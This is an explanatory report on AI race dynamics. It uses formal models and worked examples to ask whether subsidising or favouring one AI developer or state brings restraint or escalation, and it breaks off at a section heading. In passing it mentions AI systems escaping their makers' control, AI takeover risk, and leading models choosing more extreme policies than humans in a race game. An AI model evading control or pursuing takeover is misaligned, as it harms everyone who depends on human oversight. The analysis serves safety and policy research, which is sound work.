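# Strengthening one AI developer or state: effects on restraint and on the race among its rivals

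## What it means to strengthen one actor, and the two opposing predictions

Companies and states are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and outsiders can change who is ahead. A government can subsidise one developer's computing power or ban chip sales to a foreign rival. An investor can fund the company that looks most careful. People often make these choices for safety as well as profit or power, because they think the race will be less dangerous with a particular developer or state in front. Whether they are right depends equally on what that actor does with its new strength and on how everyone else responds.

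The danger here is one that would harm every competitor, such as an AI system that its makers cannot control. Competition affects this danger because precautions take time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research by an international group of experts, notes that a company may lose customers to a less cautious one if it delays a release to do more testing. Countries may face a similar choice, particularly if they think others are not taking comparable measures.

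### Transfers and recipients

A *transfer* is anything that raises one actor's AI capability relative to others. The *favoured actor* is the developer or state that the transfer's sponsor wants to strengthen.

The clearest way to strengthen a developer is to supply it with compute, the specialised chips used to train and run models. Cloud companies already sell compute to some developers on special terms, and *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example. Money works less directly, because the recipient decides whether to spend it on chips or safety research. A supplier can also give only some users access to a finished model. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. The Firefox browser's developers used it to fix more security bugs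 in a month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026).

Knowledge about how to build capable systems is harder to hold back. *Distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a weaker developer gain capability without the stronger one's consent. Anthropic regards it as one reason Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that the leading developers pool their knowledge about how to make AI systems safe. But risk compensation could reduce the benefit, according to Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive model of AI competition. Suppose that a breakthrough makes AI systems safer at every level of performance. Developers can keep the added safety, or they can build more powerful and riskier systems than they would have dared to before. Competition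 pushes them towards the riskier systems and can wipe out the benefit entirely, though the group thinks it highly unlikely that total risk would end up higher than before. Risk compensation doesn't occur where developers already build the most powerful systems they can, since they can't trade the added safety for more performance. So shared safety knowledge may do the most good among the least careful developers.

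Denying something to a rival is also a transfer, since only relative capability counts. Governments often combine gifts with denials. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) points out that the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidises companies that make chips in the United States and bars them from investing in new factories for the most advanced chips in China or Russia. A gift and a denial can produce the same gap between two competitors, but a gift adds resources to the field as a whole, while a denial takes them away.

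The effect of a transfer also depends on who receives it. The *leader* is the actor ahead in capability, a *follower* is an actor behind it, and the *lead* is the gap between them, often stated in months. A thousand chips widen the lead if the leader gets them and narrow it if a follower does. A transfer can also help a follower without helping it race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries with a follower that agrees to stay out of one dangerous technology.

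A new entrant is a less straightforward case because it adds a competitor. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) nonetheless find, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, that a cautious public project can help in some circumstances. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.) A project like this is a *counterweight*, an actor that its sponsors strengthen so that its presence makes rivals more careful. The founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, hoped their companies would have this effect.

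### The restraint prediction

One prediction is that a transfer to the right actor produces *restraint*, meaning development that is slower or safer than it would be at full speed. The transfer lengthens the favoured actor's lead, so that actor can delay a release or move staff to safety work and still be in front. On this view it does so, and its rivals either conclude that they cannot win and drop out, or copy its caution.

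Some planners treat a lead as time available for safety work. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes one plan in which the US government secures one to three years for this work, and another in which a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. (Misalignment is the failure of an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intended.) Anthropic applies similar reasoning to states. It argues that if American and Chinese developers are closely matched, companies will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It thinks that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China go best from such a position. Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors,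 which is a reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it.

Rivals might become less dangerous by giving up the race or by copying a leader's caution, but these two routes require conflicting conditions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) notes that an actor which learns it is far behind may cede the prize, which lowers risk. This requires a lead so long that chasing it looks pointless, whereas copying requires rivals that are still in the race and believe they have room to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls copying a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. He also accepts that the American lead over China limits how far democratic countries can slow down. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues includes a version of the copying route.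 *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) explains that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. They are responding to the commitment, which a lead makes easier to keep but which they still have to believe.

### The escalation prediction

In the opposing prediction, the transfer still lengthens the lead, but the favoured actor uses its new chips or money to go faster instead of showing restraint. Its rivals see the gap growing and respond by speeding up, cutting safety or attacking.

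An actor with a long lead may still not slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for returns, harm that falls on other people, and the contest for the prize. A long lead weakens only the third. A developer with no rival in sight would still want its profits soon and would still leave outsiders to bear much of the damage from an accident.

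Among states, a further reason is that officials may regard the lead itself as the safety policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises this view and quotes Vice President Vance, who argued in Paris that only American AI leadership can protect American AI in a world of weaponised systems. President Trump answered calls to slow down by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reports in *AI slow down* (2026). Someone who thinks this way will never see any part of the lead as time that can be given up. The *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a planning document for AI safety work, assumes a similar attitude in companies. It expects that a leader one to twelve months ahead will by default lean towards proceeding, and will accept a large risk of AI takeover to improve its chance of winning. This is an assumption and not a finding, but it comes from people who want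 the lead used for safety.

The prediction about rivals rests on an observation in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that building AGI without regard for its safety is faster and easier than building it safely. A follower can therefore catch up by dropping precautions. The same work warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI system if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Stafford and colleagues find, however, that a follower holds back from a risky technology when it is much less capable than the leader or only moderately hostile to it, and gambles when it is both close in capability and very hostile.

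Attack is the most drastic response. A state that expects a rival's technology to shift the balance of power may strike before that happens. The rival may promise not to exploit its future strength, but the promise may not reassure the other state because the rival cannot bind itself to keep it. This is called a *commitment problem*. Yet Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, cite two proposals for using the threat to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres to sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

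A transfer *backfires* when it raises the shared risk that its sponsor hoped to lower. I think the two predictions differ less over the size of the transfer than over whether the leader sees its lead as time it can spend, and whether the followers see that lead as impossible to close or as an emergency.

### Four outcomes that can come apart

People arguing about strengthening one actor often conflate the effects on that actor's caution, its rivals' caution, the speed of the whole field and the total risk of disaster, but evidence about one of these effects is not evidence about the others.

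Alder and Birch are two hypothetical laboratories that start level. A government wants Alder to win and considers giving it a moderate or a large grant of chips. For now, we assume that only the laboratory that finishes first can cause a disaster.

| | No grant | Moderate grant | Large grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's chance of finishing first | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Risk of disaster if Alder finishes first | 10% | 8% | 5% |
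| Risk of disaster if Birch finishes first | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Years until one of them finishes | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Total risk of disaster | 10% | 12.8% | 7.5% |

With the moderate grant, Alder becomes more careful, as the government hoped, but the total risk rises to 12.8% (0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 20%) because Birch cuts corners and still wins four times in ten. With the large grant, Birch is even more reckless, but it wins so rarely that the total risk falls to 7.5%. The field speeds up in both cases.

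The result changes if either laboratory can cause a disaster, whether or not it finishes first. If the same percentages are each laboratory's separate risk, the total risk is 19% with no grant, 26.4% with the moderate grant and 33.5% with the large one. The large grant, previously the best option, is now the worst. But if the large grant made Birch give up altogether, only Alder's 5% risk would remain.

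In a published model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, speed and risk also don't always rise together: more resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the chance that it ends in catastrophe depends on how many companies are competing. According to UChicago News, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because developers have room to invest in it alongside capability.

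### The concepts behind the models

The *safety-performance trade-off* is the degree to which spending time or resources on safety reduces the chance of winning. *Racing to the Precipice*, an early paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), models it in its simplest form. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.9 and precaution 0.6 scores 0.3, so it loses to a weaker team with capability 0.5 and precaution 0.1, which scores 0.4. Jensen and colleagues allow the trade-off to be weaker, absent or even reversed, so that safety improves the chance of winning. This might happen with self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are safe.

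*Shared disaster risk* is the chance of a catastrophe that harms every competitor, whoever causes it. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, faced both this risk and the trade-off. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Edward Teller feared a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but some worry lasted until after the first test, and uncertainty about Germany's progress was a reason to go ahead. In AI, the risk may also persist after development stops. Fudenberg and Koh imagine a safety threshold that rises steadily as research advances. Both companies are in danger whenever the most capable system is above the threshold, so a pause doesn't end the danger until the threshold catches up. *Pacing* means advancing capability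 only as fast as safety measures improve.

*Enmity* measures how much worse an actor considers a rival's victory than its own. Armstrong and colleagues give an actor a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival succeeds. Enmity runs from 0, where the actor does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. An actor's enmity therefore equals the largest risk of disaster it would accept to win, if the alternative were victory for a perfectly safe rival. For example, an actor with an enmity of 0.1 would accept a risk of up to 10%, and one with an enmity of 1 would accept any risk short of certain disaster.

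*Decisiveness* is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues write an actor's chance of victory in a form equivalent to 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × gap)), where the gap is its performance minus its rival's and *m* is the decisiveness. With a gap of 0.1, the actor ahead wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if *m* is 10, and 99% if *m* is 50. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when progress depends on searching through many untried ideas. High decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because even a small cut in safety effort can decide who wins.

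Most of the models are solved by finding a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

### What each kind of evidence can establish

A formal model can show that a chain of reasoning is consistent and under what conditions its conclusion would reverse, but not which conditions hold between actual companies or states. Some results are also less general than they sound. Jensen and colleagues, for example, checked their claims by computer at many chosen settings and say that these are not strict mathematical results.

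In some experiments, people play such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous move and their own position, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This is good evidence of a human tendency, but weaker evidence of how a company board or government would act with months to deliberate and much more to lose. Replacing the participants with AI models does not solve this problem. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading models follow more extreme policies than people in a similar idealised race. Strategy exercises with experienced officials are closer to real deliberation and can reveal responses that no modeller thought of, but organisers run too few to estimate how likely any response is.

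The record of nuclear assistance and arms transfers comes from decisions with real stakes, but it suffers from selection bias. States tend to arm partners that are already in danger, so a war that follows a transfer might have happened anyway. The conduct of today's AI companies is the most direct evidence, but also the thinnest. There are few such companies, each has an interest in how outsiders see its motives, and nobody can observe how their rivals would have behaved without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence of long-term effectiveness even for the safety measures that several of these companies have adopted voluntarily.

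## Models of a single choice: how a subsidy to one developer changes the chance of disaster

In the simplest formal models of an AI race, each developer chooses once how careful to be, knowing that its rivals face the same choice. A transfer changes the conditions of this choice by making one developer more capable or its compute cheaper, and it helps if it lowers the chance of disaster. Results differ between models, mainly because of different assumptions about who can cause a disaster and whether more powerful systems are harder to make safe.

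### A leader can only be as safe as its lead allows

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score (capability minus precaution) wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. The winner's level of precaution, or safety, *s*, is also the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

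Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but every increase in safety lowers its score and makes it easier to beat. If it chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only with a safety level just below *s* − Δ. The follower's AI would then succeed with a probability of almost *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If the follower lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s* and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*. So the follower holds back as long as

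*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader picks the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A gap of 0.3 lowers the chance to 40%, and a gap of 0.5 or more lowers it to zero.

Under these rules, a transfer to the leader never does harm, but a transfer to the follower usually does. Suppose Alder and Birch, the laboratories from the earlier example, have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and a sponsor strengthens Birch.

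| Grant to Birch | Birch's capability | Laboratory ahead | Gap | Safety of the laboratory ahead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | Alder | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Alder | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | Neither | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | Birch | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | Birch | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | Birch | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Safety falls to zero as Birch catches up, and it recovers only as Birch pulls ahead. The sponsor has to raise Birch's capability by twice the original gap just to return to the original risk. The sponsor's greater trust in Birch doesn't change this, because the teams in the model all have the same values and differ only in capability.

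The greater the enmity, the less an increase in lead adds to the leader's safety. An extra 0.1 of lead adds 0.2 to safety if enmity is 0.5, but only 0.1 if enmity is 1. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as fixed, but a transfer could increase it, particularly if the transfer is a ban on sales to the rival. If a transfer increased the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

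### When the same compute buys safety and performance

Jensen and colleagues have each actor buy compute and divide it between performance and safety, so a sponsor can help an actor by lowering its price. The compute produces results according to two formulas:

performance = *B* × (compute spent on performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (compute spent on safety)^*α* × performance^(−*θ*)

*B* and *A* measure how good the actor is at producing performance and safety, and *β* and *α* measure how fast each grows with extra compute. *θ* measures the strength of the safety-performance trade-off. A more powerful system is harder to make safe if *θ* is positive and easier if it is negative.

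An actor's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so an actor with three times its rival's performance wins 75% of the time. Luck therefore matters more than it would if the highest score always won. If an actor's safety score is *s*, the chance that its system does not cause a disaster is *s*/(1 + *s*). A score of 1 means a 50% chance, and a score of 9 means 90%.

Each actor's payoff is its chance of winning without a disaster, minus the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it does, *d*, minus the actor's compute bill. Losing to a safe rival is worth 0. If we ignore the compute bill, *d* = 0 corresponds to an enmity of 1, since losing is then as bad as a disaster. A *d* of 1 corresponds to an enmity of 0.5.

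The models add up the risk in one of two ways, matching the two versions of the earlier example. Under *winner-only risk*, only the winning system can cause a disaster. Under *independent risks*, any actor's system can, so the chance of a safe outcome is the product of the actors' individual chances of safety, and a reckless follower matters much more.

Jensen and colleagues find the equilibrium with a computer program that adjusts each actor's spending in response to its rival's until neither wants to change. They first vary the price of compute for two identical actors. A higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and less likely if *θ* is smaller.

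For example, suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and an actor has a safety score of 4, which means its system is 80% safe. The actor then gets four times as much compute for both safety and performance. If *θ* is 0, its safety score doubles to 8 and its system is 89% safe. If *θ* is 1, the score stays at 4. If *θ* is 2, the score halves to 2 and the system is only 67% safe, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Cheap compute for everyone is therefore harmful when systems become much harder to make safe as they become more powerful.

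### Why small and large subsidies have opposite effects

If the sponsor subsidises only one actor, a large enough subsidy can bring the chance of a safe outcome as close to certainty as the sponsor likes, provided the actors would lose something in a disaster. But a smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, unless the safety-performance trade-off is weak. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of this work, warns that safety can be especially poor when one actor has only a small advantage, because those behind may try to catch up by giving up safety.

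The contest rule helps explain this reversal. If an actor wins with probability *q*, improving its performance by 1% raises that probability by about *q*(1 − *q*) percentage points. The gain is 0.25 points when *q* is 50%, 0.24 when it is 60%, 0.09 when it is 90% and 0.01 when it is 99%.

A subsidy that raises the favoured actor's chance from 50% to 60% therefore barely changes its incentive to race, or its rival's, since *q*(1 − *q*) is the same for both. But cheaper compute leads the favoured actor to build a more powerful system, which is harder to make safe. By contrast, a subsidy that raises its chance to 99% removes nearly all the reward for further performance, so the favoured actor can spend its cheap compute on safety. The follower also has little left to race for, but it has a reason to be careful because a disaster would still hurt it. This is probably why the result requires a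 disaster cost above zero.

The result also depends on the prize being fixed. Better performance makes an actor more likely to win, but it does not make winning more valuable or bring it sooner. Jensen and colleagues note that the result no longer strictly holds if actors want advanced AI early for its own sake. A favoured actor with that preference would spend some of its subsidy on speed even without a serious rival.

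*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a rough idea of how much that might matter. In its main scenario, three companies each spend half of their compute on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, they cut capability research to 0.33% of their compute and the probability falls to 12%, even though they still discount future profits by 3% a year. So ordinary impatience would leave most of the benefit intact. But the 75% is an illustrative assumption, and the strength of the contest was chosen to make the companies race at the assumed speed. A developer that must repay investors soon may also be much less patient than a 3% discount rate implies.

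### Strengthening the stronger or the weaker developer

Most sponsors can't afford an overwhelming subsidy, so they need to know who should receive a modest one. Jensen and colleagues compare two actors that differ only in how well they turn compute into performance. In their illustration, one is twice as productive as the other, and the subsidy halves the price the recipient pays for compute.

When the trade-off is strong, helping the more productive actor is usually better than helping its rival. Neither wants to spend much on safety, and a wider gap relieves some of the pressure on the leader. Helping the less productive actor only narrows the gap. This agrees with the result for Alder and Birch.

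When the trade-off is weak and risks are independent, it is better to help the less productive actor. Both actors are willing to invest in safety while the gap between them is small, but a wider gap would push the follower to cut back on safety. Under winner-only risk, this does less damage, so helping the more productive actor is better whenever *θ* is above −1, that is, unless performance makes safety much cheaper.

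When the trade-off in the illustration is very strong, any modest subsidy is worse than none. A sponsor who asks only which developer to support leaves out the option of supporting neither.

### Why helping the more careful developer can do harm

Sponsors usually want to strengthen the developer that seems most careful. Jensen and colleagues call an actor *safety-conscious* if it believes that safety is expensive, which in their model means that *A* is low. In their main example, the true value of *A* is 10. The safety-conscious actor knows this, but its rival believes that *A* is higher and so expects a little spending to produce a lot of safety.

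If the rival is badly mistaken and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the safety-conscious actor is better, because the rival would think its system was already safe and spend the money on performance. But if the rival is only somewhat mistaken, subsidising the safety-conscious actor often makes a disaster more likely, and it can be better to subsidise the rival. When the risks are independent, even a large difference in beliefs does not guarantee that the safety-conscious actor is the right one to subsidise.

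This happens because the two actors react differently to falling behind. When the careful actor receives the subsidy, its rival cuts safety to keep up, and the careful actor may not be able to offset this by spending more on safety itself. When the less careful actor receives it, that actor is under less pressure and can spend more on safety, while the careful actor, now behind, does not give up much safety to catch up.

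The same problem arises if *safety-conscious* means that an actor considers a disaster worse. In one example, one actor considers a disaster twice as bad as the other does, and subsidising the less worried actor is better at every strength of the trade-off shown. In another, safety is ten times as easy to produce and performance half as easy, and subsidising the more worried actor is better once the trade-off is strong enough. So even the direction of the effect depends on technical conditions that a sponsor would struggle to measure.

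Emery-Xu and colleagues find a related effect between states. They assume that democracies consider a disaster more harmful than autocracies do. A democracy then chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy's corner-cutting.

These results apply to actors that want to win and value safety because a disaster would spoil the victory or harm them in other ways. Jensen and colleagues point out that the results do not apply to an actor that cares only about safety. Few developers that need customers or investors fit that description. A sponsor therefore needs to know how the rival would behave if it fell behind, as well as how careful the favoured actor is.

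Attaching conditions to the subsidy may avoid some of the harm. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* suggests a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than a plain subsidy. Competition could still erode part of the gain. In the scenario from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a rule that makes every company raise its safety spending from 5% to 25% of its compute lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. The companies respond by raising their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows, and take that compute from their customers.

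### How the number of competitors changes the result

Some transfers create a new competitor or enrich all the existing ones. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. If more companies share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

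Beyond a critical number of companies, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe victory is worth 100 to the winner, that every company loses 300 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% with two equal companies and 30% with four. Each of two companies expects to gain 15 (0.5 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300). Each of four expects to lose 72.5 (0.25 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300). But if one of the four dropped out and the chance of catastrophe stayed at 30%, it would expect to lose 90, so it is better off racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competitive pressure forces companies to invest and deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss.

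At this critical number, extra resources for each company also stop lowering the chance of catastrophe and start raising it. One plausible explanation is that extra resources end the race sooner. If companies expect to gain from AGI, the race becomes more valuable to them even if they don't hurry, so they can put more into safety. If they expect to lose from it, the loss comes sooner, and they have more reason to try to win the race as compensation.

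UChicago Harris (2026) reports that Dziuda, one of the researchers, suggests on this basis that governments might first limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The order matters because, in this model, giving more chips to every company in a crowded field would make AGI arrive sooner and make it more dangerous.

A counterweight, such as the cautious public project that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider, is harder to assess because it adds a competitor, and it has to calm its rivals enough to offset the risk it adds by joining the race. In other models, additional competitors can raise the chance of disaster substantially. Armstrong and colleagues give a formula for teams that know each other's capabilities. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 42% with two teams and 67% with five, because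 the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability when there are more teams. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that when one company commits to moving slowly, its rivals can either slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. If one company holds back slightly from an equal race, its *N* − 1 rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each company would keep without winning it. If the prize is smaller than this, they speed up. With two companies, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize has to be more than 3 times what each would keep, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times.

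The condition reflects two opposing incentives. When one company slows down, its rivals become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But in a crowded race each rival starts with a low chance of winning, and an extra month's lead is worth more as that chance rises towards 50%. The fear of losing the prize then outweighs the temptation to chase it only if the prize is large. A sponsor who hopes that a careful company will set an example therefore has more reason for that hope when there are two serious competitors than when there are five.

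### When knowledge of the gap calms the race

A large grant or an export ban is usually public, so it changes the capability gap between teams and also reveals something about it. Revealing the gap can raise or lower the chance of disaster, depending on the gap's size. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a capability of 0.9, one rival and an enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.6 if it does not know its rival's capability. This means a 40% chance of disaster if the team wins. If both teams learn the gap, the chance of disaster rises to 80% for a gap of 0.1, stays at 40% for a gap of 0.3, and falls to zero for a gap of 0.5.

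Emery-Xu and colleagues extend this model to less decisive races, in which luck also plays a part. When capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. On average, revealing capabilities makes the race more dangerous only if decisiveness is high. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than secrecy once decisiveness exceeds 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

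This is because luck matters most to states that know the gap between them is small. As luck plays a larger part, a small cut in safety gains them much less, and both states quickly become more careful. States that are unsure of the gap respond less to this change.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with historical races. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States knew that it was only slightly behind and hurried its own first satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa hid its progress towards nuclear weapons and avoided provoking a race. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union also exaggerated its missile production, hoping the United States would give up. American officials could not check the claim and expanded their own programme instead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

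These cases fit the model, but its creators chose them as illustrations, and each has other possible explanations. In the missile race, the supposed follower was ahead, so the case is better evidence that unverified boasts can provoke a rival than that a real, visible gap would have discouraged one. It is still relevant to transfers, since a sponsor that exaggerates its favoured actor's new strength may alarm rivals without giving that actor a real lead.

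### Which assumptions decide the result

The models differ most on the effect of giving a small advantage to one of two equal competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, equality is the worst case and any lead makes the race safer, whereas in Jensen and colleagues' model a small subsidy can make it more dangerous. The results differ partly because equal teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have already given up all safety. They also differ because the leader in that model always wins, so the follower's recklessness does no damage, and because extra capability does not make safety harder to achieve.

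The last of these assumptions suggests that giving compute to one developer and denying it to a rival could have different effects even if they produce the same gap. A gift of compute leads to more powerful systems, which are more dangerous if the trade-off is strong. Raising the price of compute for the rival widens the gap without this effect. The models therefore offer some support for export controls over subsidies, but only if the rival doesn't respond with greater enmity, a possibility none of them allows for.

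Whether the follower can cause a disaster matters just as much. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that in the most decisive races, where the leader always wins, the follower's safety level is (1 − *e*) times the leader's, where *e* is enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.3. If both developers kept these safety levels but either system could cause a disaster, the chance of one would be 82%, compared with 40% if only the leader's system could. With a gap of 0.5, the leader would be completely safe, but the follower would leave a 50% chance of disaster, and widening the gap further would not reduce it.

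In practice the choices would also change, probably for the worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states invest less in safety when the loser contributes more to the risk, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. If neither state knows its capability, enmity is 0.9, and winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, safety can fall to 55% of what it would be if only the winner contributed.

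It isn't clear whether independent risks or winner-only risk suits AI better. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* allows a catastrophe to start at any company, whereas Fudenberg and Koh link the danger to the most capable system. A follower's model may be too weak to escape human control, which supports winner-only risk. But followers in AI are often only months behind, so any capability that makes the leader's system dangerous will probably reach theirs soon. A sponsor therefore seems safer planning for independent risks, which are also less favourable to modest subsidies for a careful leader.

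There is more agreement about strengthening a follower. If safety reduces performance and the transfer only brings the follower level with the leader, the race usually becomes more dangerous. The main exception, described by Jensen and colleagues, is when the trade-off between safety and performance is weak, so close competitors still have good reason to be safe. Customers could weaken the trade-off by refusing to buy unsafe products, but this would do little about dangers that appear only after a system is in use.

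The follower has little choice in these models about whether to race at all. Jensen and colleagues do not let actors enter or leave the competition, so the closest a rival can come to dropping out is to spend very little. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a large advantage for the first to deploy leads companies to release systems prematurely, but that companies may also wait and let their rivals take the risk of experimenting. A transfer that puts one developer ahead could therefore persuade others to hold back and learn from its mistakes, if deploying second is still profitable.

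When each developer chooses only once, it also cannot react to what a rival has just done. Followers cannot wait to see whether the leader keeps its promise to be careful, and the leader cannot slow down now and speed up later if a rival gets close. Fudenberg and Koh let companies change speed at every moment, and the participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* responded to their opponents' last move.

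## Models of a race over time: when a leader pauses, when a follower gambles, and when sharing helps

When competitors can respond to each other during a race, a longer lead sometimes makes the leader less willing to wait for safety research to catch up, and helping a follower sometimes makes the race safer.

### When a leader is willing to wait

Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (racing). A company's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. When the more capable company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk can grow as that company gets further above it.

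Until then, a company earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows. Its profit at any moment is exp(*αA* − *βB*), where *A* is its own capability, *B* is its rival's, and *α* is larger than *β*. The race has no finishing line. Development costs nothing, so danger is the only reason to slow down.

A company on the threshold can race, or it can pace by moving at speed *g*. If both companies race instead of pacing, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because each gains from its own extra progress and loses from its rival's. But if the rival will race regardless, a company that paces gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. Whether these amounts are worth the danger depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the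 actual, changing risk.

| Effective hazard | What the companies do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | They race, and two level companies on the threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing can last, but racing at all times cannot |

In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle range. The leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1, and the discount rate is 3. If both companies race from now on, the leader can expect a total of 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit.

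Suppose the leader instead slows to the threshold's speed. The follower closes the gap in 0.2 units of time. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its total falls to 0.3396. A leader that expects this will race from the start. But if the follower also slows down once it has caught up, the leader's total is 0.3699, which is better than racing. The leader would therefore do better to slow down if it saw at least a 17% chance that the follower would do the same after catching up.

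So a leader with the same lead, technology and danger can either show restraint or race, depending on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. A transfer that changes only the lead doesn't determine which it will do, but credible promises or threats might. Fudenberg and Koh show that two companies can keep pacing if each expects both to race permanently after any breach.

### Why a longer lead can make waiting less attractive

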